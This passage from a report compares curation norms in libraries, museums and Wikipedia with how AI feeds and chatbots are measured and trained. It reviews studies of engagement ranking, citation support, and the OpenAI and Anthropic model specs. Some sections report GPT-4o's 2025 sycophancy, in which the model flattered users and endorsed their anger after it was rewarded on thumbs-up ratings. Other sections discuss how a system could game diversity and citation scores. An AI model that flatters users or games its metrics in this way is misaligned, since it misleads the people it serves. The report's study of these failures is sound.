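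A good match to the whole population can also hide errors about its parts. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall. Only four of the 70 works in their survey met their criteria for measuring Overton pluralism against a real population, and none of the four measured it separately for countries or subgroups.

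Covering many views is also different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore, a measure of such coverage, has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A cautious answer in the middle may leave people on every side feeling that their case hasn't been made. A developer who tests only for neutrality could therefore end up with a chatbot that covers fewer views.

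### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Provenance is easier to turn into a number, at least in part, because a tester can compare a claim with the page cited for it. *Wyvern* (2026) uses two standard measures:

citation recall = claims that their cited pages support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that help to support their claims ÷ all citations

A language model checks whether the sources cited for each claim together support it. If they do, a citation counts as helpful when it supports the claim by itself or when the other sources would not be enough without it. Here is a short answer about the pool, with invented sources.

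| Sentence | Cited source | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| The pool lost $400,000 last year. | Council accounts | The same figure |
| It is the only pool within ten miles. | Council accounts | Nothing about other pools |
| Local swimming clubs oppose closure. | None | |
| They have collected 2,000 signatures. | Newspaper article; a club's home page | The article reports the petition and the clubs' opposition; the home page mentions neither |

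The first and last sentences have support, so citation recall is 2/4. Of the four citations, only the accounts in the first sentence and the newspaper article in the last help support their sentences, so precision is also 2/4.

The same answer scores higher under the definition in *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which lets a sentence draw support from sources cited in nearby sentences. With a window of one sentence, the newspaper article supports the third sentence, and the share of supported sentences rises to 3/4. This may be closer to how people read a paragraph, but the difference in definitions makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. Benchmarks also treat partial support differently. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, a citation is precise if it supports at least one claim in its sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had people label each citation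 as giving full, partial or no support, and judge whether several pages together supported the whole statement.

All these definitions leave out much of what a museum means by provenance. Suppose the $400,000 figure came instead from the campaign group's incomplete report, and a newspaper repeated it. A chatbot citing the newspaper would get a perfect score because the page contains the claim. The score doesn't depend on where the newspaper found the figure, whether its source had an interest in the result, or what the source left out.

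A stricter test, similar to ICOM's due diligence, could record whether the answer names the earliest available source for each important claim. In the example, the chatbot would fail unless it attributed the figure to the campaign group. This test would take more work, and some claims could be traced only to a dead link or an unnamed official.

### What practitioners mean by diversity

The people who run public collections don't agree on what to measure. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public organisations that were using or considering recommenders (six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation). They also asked each person to choose a diverse set of five items from 15 while thinking aloud.

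The news organisation mainly wanted to keep people well informed, and it saw diversity as part of reporting, from the choice of stories to the people covering them. The broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves in programmes but also to encounter people unlike them. The library wanted to get more people reading and to correct for a catalogue with many white, male American authors. Its staff disagreed about whether reading only comics was acceptable or whether the recommender should push such readers towards more literary books.

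Vrijenhoek and colleagues sorted the ways of choosing items into four tactics, which are to pick items that differ from one another, pick single items that contain several perspectives, choose according to what a particular user already knows, or compare the selection with the outside world. The last tactic can mean reflecting society, for example by showing political parties roughly in proportion to their seats, or it can mean deliberately giving more space to people with less power.

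These tactics can give opposite results. A televised debate between all the main parties is diverse as a single item, but software that assigns one viewpoint to each item would not measure that diversity. The interviewees sometimes wanted less diversity. A library might hold reading time constant and vary the subject, and a news organisation would not lower its standards to add variety. Several people said a selection should be "diverse enough", which again requires a reference and a threshold.

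Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely and that each organisation should explain what it means by the term. The sample was only twelve people, eleven of them white and nine of them men, so the study cannot establish what most practitioners think. But it does show that a developer could not simply ask curators for the right formula.

In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) tried to turn such views into measures, working with Monasterium.net, an archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They held five one-hour focus groups of five people each. One group was for archivists and librarians, and the others were for organisations that supply the material, people who run the platform, researchers and teachers who use it, and publishers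 who build on it.

Participants across the groups rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. One asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another suggested that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that reason. But a platform specialist saw some use for popularity as a way to introduce newcomers to the collection. Participants disagreed more over whether to represent all collections equally or highlight the best items, and over whether researchers want surprises or only the charters they asked for.

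The researchers turned these discussions into eight proposed measures, two for each stage of a scholar's work.

| Stage | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path; how fairly it represents different archives, periods and document types |
| Interaction | Whether recommendations adapt to the user's changing question; whether the user's controls improve the results |
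| Integration | Relevance, adjusted for how well each item is catalogued; help in finding connections between documents |
| Impact | Use of recommended items in publications and teaching; balance between the groups' priorities |

A commercial feed would probably not measure most of these. The adjustment for cataloguing is especially useful, because a poorly described charter is hard to find, however valuable it is. One participant warned that the available data "perpetuates the interests of the scientists of the 19th and early 20th century". Matching recommendations to the existing collection would preserve that bias, so the choice of reference mix matters here as much as it does for news.

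Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues describe the measures as directions that still need testing. They have not shown that high scores would satisfy the people in the focus groups, few of whom were ordinary users. Measuring the use of charters in publications would also take years, too long for a developer who updates a ranking every month.

### How the measures could be gamed

A system trained to raise any of these scores could do so without serving readers better. The table lists some of the easiest ways to do this and where each measure may fit best.

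| Measure | An easy way to raise the score | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a reference mix | Give the other side its share of words but choose its weakest arguments | Check |
| Commonality | Define a tiny category and put the same few items in every list | Objective, alongside usefulness |
| Overton coverage | Give every view one vague sentence | Check |
| Citation recall | Attach many pages to each claim, or make only claims that are easy to source | Constraint |
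| Citation precision | Cite very little | Constraint, together with recall |
| Use of archive items in research | Recommend items that scholars already cite often | Check |

Commonality works well as an objective because it varies by degree and a program can calculate it directly from the lists. Because the score uses a logarithm, raising one user's familiarity from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8, which favors the people who have seen least. But the score reaches its maximum only when everyone sees everything in the chosen categories, so engineers would need to combine it with a measure of usefulness. Editors should also settle the categories before anyone tunes the system. This objective makes more sense for films and music than for a chatbot's answers, because most questions don't involve a category of culture that everyone ought to encounter.

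Citation support is a good constraint because it gives a yes-or-no result for each claim. Before showing an answer, the system could remove any factual claim that its sources do not support, or mark the claim as unsourced. Measuring both recall and precision makes either one harder to game. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* points out that a response that cited every web page for every statement would have high recall but low precision. A chatbot that cited unreliable pages could still score well on both, so the constraint also needs a standard for sources.

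Distance from a reference mix is a poor constraint unless a separate rule forbids leaving views out. In the roof example, a limit of 0.23 from the due-weight mix would allow a chatbot to omit the repair view. Using the distance as an objective would also require an agreed reference mix for every disputed question, and whoever set those mixes would have great influence over what people read. Using it as a check would require them only for a sample of questions. A panel could set these in advance, publish its reasons and report the distance from both an equal mix and a due-weight mix.

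*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains models to cover several views, which already comes close to making Overton coverage a training target. This may help models that usually give only one side, but they could learn to satisfy the AI judge by listing positions without reasons. To check for this, people who hold each view could read a sample of answers and say whether they state the best argument for it.

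Measuring coverage can also show when the citation rule excludes a viewpoint. The council's accountants publish reports, but the pool's regular swimmers may not, so a chatbot that drops every unsourced claim could drop the swimmers' view. Its coverage would then fall from four clusters to three, even though its citation scores would be perfect. The developer could then look for a source that records what the swimmers think, such as the minutes of a public meeting.

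## Experiments on what engagement and user preference select

Curation norms are worth adding to a system only if its current training target selects something worse. Whether it does depends on what we mean by "what users want", which covers at least three things. Behaviour is what people do, such as replying to a post or coming back the next day. Immediate approval is what they say on the spot, for example with a thumbs-up. Considered judgement is what they would say after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

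A resident might reply angrily to an insulting post about the swimming pool, then say in a survey that she would rather not see such posts. A week later, after reading the council's accounts, she might decide that a dull summary of them was the most useful post in her feed. Platforms record the reply automatically and can easily collect the survey answer. Hardly anyone collects her later judgement, because that requires contacting people again after they have checked the facts.

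### Twitter's ranking and two alternatives

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, directly compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

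The chronological list is a useful baseline because some people choose to follow angry accounts. If the engagement list is angrier than the chronological one, the followed accounts alone cannot explain the difference. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
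| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means there is roughly a 63% chance that a random tweet from the engagement list is angrier than a random tweet from the chronological list. A difference of 0.06 gives roughly 52%, and no difference would give 50%.

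Engagement ranking was slightly better than chronological order at choosing tweets that people wanted, and readers reported a little more happiness as well as more anger. Twitter's own tests had also found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. But it was worse at choosing political tweets, where a librarian would worry most about balance.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those on the engagement list. They also expressed less hostility towards the reader's own political side, but about as much towards the other side. The list was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets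 from the other side.

By the standard of the Library Bill of Rights, then, asking people what they want made one problem better and another worse. Some narrow reading seems to come from impulsive clicks, and reflection can reduce it. Milli and colleagues cite work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, which found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Political loyalty seems to be different, perhaps because people endorse it when they stop to think.

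Many tweets had the same score, so if a reader said yes to 14 of them, four would be dropped at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favor of less politically hostile tweets, the list became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The list did no worse on readers' own ratings, since the rule only chose between tweets they had rated equally. A curator's norm could also be used to break ties, and there would be many to break as long as users rate things on a scale with only a few points.

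The third list was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used it as their feed. Half of the tweets available for it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have had few civil tweets from the other side to draw on. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covers one moment on a platform that has since changed its formula several times.

### Likes, replies and stated values

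Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X.

 

Researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers could then see which values became more common when X chose posts for the For You feed.

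Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's stated values. People's own actions help explain the difference.

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
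| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They hypothesize that the feed may therefore show argumentative users more of what they argue with. Their data on personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, few of them replies, and a second study found a slightly positive match for Republicans.

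If the hypothesis is right, part of the trouble with engagement comes from which behaviour a platform counts, and the platform could fix that part without a professional code by giving reposts more weight and replies less. It could also ask people about their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which users weight basic values and a language model labels posts so the feed can follow those weights. Such a feed would still leave out whatever its user doesn't value, including views a library would try to stock.

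Rankings influence even the choice to follow an account, which seems the most deliberate choice of all. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

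Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that users kept following the accounts they had found through it. A developer who treats the accounts a user follows as evidence of independent taste is therefore partly measuring the effects of the old ranking. Users' party loyalties didn't change. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm also showed traditional news outlets less prominently.

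### Feeds re-ranked for less hostility

Other researchers have reordered real feeds to see how this affects readers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X for 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four.

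After three days without changes, one treatment group had flagged posts moved down their feeds for a week, and another had extra flagged posts added. Each had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The first treatment cut people's exposure to flagged posts by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the feed with fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

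In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder reports that in the published version, people with the calmer feed spent slightly less time on X. The researchers also found that flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than other posts. This fits poorly with the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility in particular. It may mostly favour political posts, and hostile ones along with them, but Milli and colleagues measured hostility differently and more than a year earlier, so the studies are only roughly comparable.

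Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that they did not remove any posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. The ALA might not accept that defence, since it objects in its AI guidance to pushing material down as well as removing it. The method also resembles Asheim's censor more than his selector, because it counts a post's faults and ignores its merits. It moves even an accurate, well-sourced post down the page if the post shows four of the eight features.

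A larger experiment tested rules that select for merits too. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. The table shows the effect of each on an index of polarization, which combines feelings towards the two parties with willingness to have friends in the other party.

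| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which people or groups depart from their side's usual views | Not significant |
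| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, though a platform could sustain it indefinitely. The researchers found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had chosen in advance. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce half a false positive on average, and the polarization result only just passed that threshold, so it deserves some caution. It agrees with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, but earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that restored chronological order, limited reshares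 or showed fewer like-minded sources had no measurable effect on polarization.

Use of the platforms barely changed. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A company could apparently adopt some of these rules without losing much business, and X's existing ranking may not be the best one for keeping people on X. However, these figures cover only desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

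Add News comes closest to a library's approach, because someone chose the sources for their quality and range before the software matched stories to each reader's interests. News made up at most 15% of the feed. Add News reduced polarization about as much as any other ranking, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. Their knowledge of the news did not improve significantly. Stray and colleagues don't know why the experience got worse. News can be depressing, and the added stories may have pushed out posts that people valued.

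The experiment found no gain in knowledge, which is the more awkward result for anyone who hopes that better sources will make people better informed. Six months of seeing good outlets in a small part of a feed may be too little, or participants may have learned the news elsewhere. A librarian could also reply that a collection exists to make sound information available, so a test of everyone's knowledge is the wrong measure. The experiment's main success was in getting participants to like the other party more, an outcome that no selection policy mentions.

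### Votes on answers with citations

Chatbots bring a different problem, because a user may approve of an answer without being able to tell how good it is. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,650 votes in March, April and May 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers analysed the votes with the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models, adding terms for features of the answers:

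P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + βd)

Here d is how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.21. If two answers come from equally strong models and one scores one unit higher on citations, the formula gives it a 55% chance of winning.

The researchers then had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims. β was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In the example above, these give winning chances of 57.2% and 56.7%, so voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

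Suppose an answer about the pool makes two claims and cites the right page for each. Adding three links to pages about other pools would lower its citation precision from 2/2 to 2/5, but on these figures it would probably win more votes. Training a chatbot on such votes could therefore reward it for adding the links. But the study shows only a correlation, because nobody added citations at random. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that voters liked.

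Users were also slightly less likely to vote for answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to vote for those that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media. This preference is partly reasonable, though it might alarm a librarian. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad or too old for the question. In one case, a user who wanted sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

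Other results support users' judgement more strongly. In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues compared a model with web search against the same model without it and hid the citations. Users preferred the version with search for factual questions, so they could recognise better information even without seeing links. Their general preference for longer answers was much weaker for factual questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got the most votes while citing fewer sources than similar models. Three experts also judged 100 pairs of answers and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time.

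Approval seems to be a reasonably good guide to qualities that people can see in an answer, such as whether it is specific and addresses the question. It is a poor guide to whether a citation supports a claim, because people have to open the cited page to find out. The next experiment could show voters the relevant passage beside each claim before they choose. If irrelevant citations then lost their advantage, that advantage would have come from how the vote was set up rather than from what users care about.

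### Flattery

User approval can also be a poor guide when the answer is about the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, at the expense of good advice. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

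An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A user asks for comments on a letter about the swimming pool, and the letter contains a false figure. A frank answer points out the mistake and scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on expected ratings. A flattering answer praises the letter and scores lower on the main signal (0.6) but higher on expected ratings (0.9).

| Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
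|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Above a weight of 25%, training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good results, and it chose to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases on the basis of such impressions, even when user tests look good. That gives professional judgement something like the role it has in a library, where staff consider patron requests but don't have to follow them.

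This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and proposed weighting long-term satisfaction heavily.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that long-term satisfaction may not be enough. The paper compares people's responses to sycophantic and non-sycophantic models in disputes with others, such as one about leaving somebody out. On the rating scale, sycophancy made people 2.1 points more convinced that they were right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers 0.6 points higher, trusted the model more and were 0.8 points more likely to say they would use it again.

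In another of the paper's analyses, the effects were smaller, at about 1.0 point for conviction and 0.5 points for willingness to make up, and adjusting for the type of dispute hardly changed them. The wish to return rose less when the sycophantic model also had a more human-like manner.

In this case participants' immediate approval and intended behaviour both favoured the sycophantic model, so a developer who checked one against the other would have seen no problem. It is less certain whether participants' considered judgement would have differed, because some people in a quarrel are in the right, and being less willing to apologise is not always a mistake. Researchers could test this by asking participants again a month later, after they had heard the other person's side.

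### The comparison with a curator's code

None of these experiments compared behaviour, approval or considered judgement with a library or museum code. Add News used a chosen list of outlets, but the researchers did not apply a library's selection criteria to individual stories, and they compared the result with the platforms' ordinary feeds. There is fairly good evidence that engagement and quick approval have particular faults, but it doesn't show whether a curator's code would avoid those faults or bring worse ones.

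A direct test could give the same questions to four versions of a chatbot. Developers would tune one to bring people back, one to get thumbs-up ratings, one to get high ratings from people who had read the cited sources, and one to get high marks from librarians applying a written selection policy. Deciding which version is best would be difficult because each would probably do best on the measure it was tuned for.

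The fairest judges might be users who had read the sources, had time to think, and had not supplied the ratings used to train the third version. If they preferred the answers written under the librarians' policy, that would support the code on grounds that a defender of user preferences could accept. If they didn't, the code's supporters would have to defend it by appealing to duties to people other than the user, such as the swimmers whose opinions an answer left out.

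## Experiments on whether models can follow written curation rules

Tuning a chatbot to earn high marks from librarians would achieve little if it learned only the cases they had marked. A selection policy is useful to a new librarian because she can apply it to books that nobody considered when writing it. Developers already train models on written principles, so the remaining question is how well models apply a profession's rules to new cases.

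### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's policy on a neutral point of view is similar to a curator's code. Under it, editors should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions, should prefer nonjudgmental language, and should indicate how prominent opposing views are. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models of the time (ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral Medium and GPT-4) could apply the part about wording. It did not test the part about the prominence of opposing views.

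The researchers took 300 passages from Wikipedia's revision history. Half were passages that an editor had flagged as biased, and half were editors' neutral rewrites. Each model had to label every passage as biased or neutral. Some prompts gave only a minimal definition of neutrality and others gave Wikipedia's own guidelines, with or without ten labelled examples on the same topic.

The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Rewording a prompt can reverse a model's verdict on a library book, but here even the full guidelines made no significant difference to accuracy. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral Medium labeled too many of them neutral. Two developers using the same policy with different models would therefore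 have enforced different standards.

Many mistakes came from reacting to a loaded word without considering who had used it. One passage accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite over armed guards in schools. GPT-4 flagged the passage for stating an opinion as fact. Museum staff have to make the same distinction when they keep a painting's derogatory old title on record without using it themselves.

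Across all models and prompts, the models recognised 63% of the biased passages and 53% of the neutral ones. A checker with this accuracy would be almost useless on ordinary text. If 50 passages in 1,000 were biased, it would flag about 32 of them and about 447 neutral ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

The task is hard for people too. Senior editors make most of these corrections, and in an earlier study ordinary readers picked out the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time. The editors' decisions are also a shifting standard. Over three years, editors made 142 rewrites of 39 facts in Wikipedia's article on clean coal technology.

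### Rewrites that readers liked better than editors' own

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to neutralize 200 passages that editors had flagged. It removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones they had removed. On average it changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed. In one passage, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", and GPT-4 deleted it too but also rewrote much of the rest.

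Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary made its removals match the editors' more often, but it also missed more of the words they had removed. With that instruction and no other aid, 47% of its removals matched, and it caught 67% of the words the editors had removed. Having it first criticise the passage under the policy, as in Constitutional AI, had the opposite effect when the researchers set no limit on changes. It caught 89% of the words, but only 29% of its removals matched.

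Additions are a bigger problem for a curator than deletions, because every new claim needs a source. But some of GPT-4's changes were arguably better than the editors'. One article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

The researchers then showed 147 Americans the rewrites without saying who had made them. The participants chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral one about 70% of the time, and usually found it more fluent. They were not Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4's improvements to grammar and style may have influenced their judgement of its neutrality. A developer who used readers' judgements to measure compliance with the neutrality policy would have concluded that GPT-4 followed it better than Wikipedia's editors did.

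GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its accuracy at spotting bias is a poor guide to what current models can do. Ashkinaze and colleagues noted that their largest model did best and that larger ones might do better. But readers and editors could easily still disagree about rewrites from a better model, because the two groups value different things. A new experiment should therefore include experienced editors among the judges.

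### Questions to a reference librarian

The first principle in the American Library Association's code of ethics commits librarians to giving everyone "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses". But an audit published in 2006 found that librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to email questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names than to those signed with white-sounding names. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested for similar differences in three large commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three small open ones (Llama 3.1, Ministral and Gemma 2).

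Each model received a one-line instruction to act as a helpful, respectful and honest librarian at a particular university. It answered emails asking about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population in two years. The names signed to the emails varied by sex and by six racial or ethnic groups, and a note gave the sender's status, such as undergraduate, professor or outside user. The researchers collected 2,500 replies from each model except Gemini, which produced 1,976.

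They then trained simple programs to use the words in a reply to guess who had sent the original email. If a model treats every group alike, these programs can do no better than chance. The table gives the highest accuracy that was statistically significant.

| What the program guessed | Chance | Highest significant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 16.7% | 18.6% (Llama 3.1) |
| Sex | 50% | 55% (Llama 3.1) |
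| Status at the university | 16.7% | 54.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Llama 3.1 was the only model with a significant result for race or sex. The difference by sex came mainly from the greeting, since 66% of its replies to women contained "dear", compared with 48% of its replies to men. All six models varied their replies by the person's status, for example by using the word "research" more with professors than with undergraduates.

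Wang and colleagues regard the differences by user status as good professional practice. That view is reasonable for differences in tone, but some of the differences could affect the service. Models tended to mention "access" less to outside users than to undergraduates, although outside users are probably the most likely to need help getting in.

The result on race is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because many of the names didn't clearly suggest a race and so gave the models little basis for discriminating. The researchers chose first names by sex alone. They chose surnames that some members of the intended group have, even if most people with the surname belong to another group. The 2006 audit used more distinctive names, so the two studies don't show that models are fairer than librarians.

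The programs also examined only vocabulary, at most the 120 most representative words, so they would probably miss a wrong population figure in one of two replies that otherwise used the same words. A full test of the norm of equal service would also have to check the facts and the recommended books. The models were given a job title instead of the code of ethics, so the study shows how they play a librarian by default but not whether reading the code would change anything.

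### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about balance

AI developers have also written their own codes, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

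Care, one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A library catalogue's chatbot might therefore have a reason to follow librarians' norms even if its instructions did not mention them. But OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and concedes that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports.

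Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out rules on balance. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes one default, which was to assume an objective point of view. The model was to explain how much support each view has and give it attention in proportion, which is close to due weight. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes two related rules. Models should not steer people by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Businesses that build products on the models can customise them, but can't claim that a product is neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

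Outsiders could enforce the rule against secret agendas fairly easily. The rule allows a campaign group to build a chatbot that argues for closing the town's swimming pool, as long as the group doesn't present the chatbot as neutral. It addresses the same kind of concealment that librarians objected to in web filters.

The default of objectivity is weaker because OpenAI placed it at the user level, where users can explicitly override it. This makes sense if balance is meant to serve the user. A librarian would also help someone who wanted only the arguments for closing the pool. But the swimmers whose case is left out have no say, and neither do the people who later read the user's leaflet.

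OpenAI has compared its model to a "high-integrity human assistant", which fits this arrangement because an assistant mainly owes duties to the person she works for. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains why the company goes no further. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad scale. Coghlan and colleagues have a similar worry about chatbots that act as teachers.

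Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The version published in January 2026 compares the role of its model, Claude, in political and moral disputes to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on heated political subjects to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust the defaults.

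A public librarian is more like a civil servant than a personal assistant, because both have to be fair to people who are not present. But judges, mediators and civil servants mostly deal with matters that other people bring to them. A curator also has to look for things nobody has asked for, which neither comparison covers.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one and thinks most of the line edits improve it. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

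A new passage in the Spec concerns the difference between immediate approval and considered judgement. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to think, but not to treat its prediction of her decision as her actual decision. For example, if a user is drafting an angry letter about the pool, the model could tell her that one of her figures leaves out the income from school lessons, then help her send whichever version she chooses.

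### The companies' tests of political even-handedness

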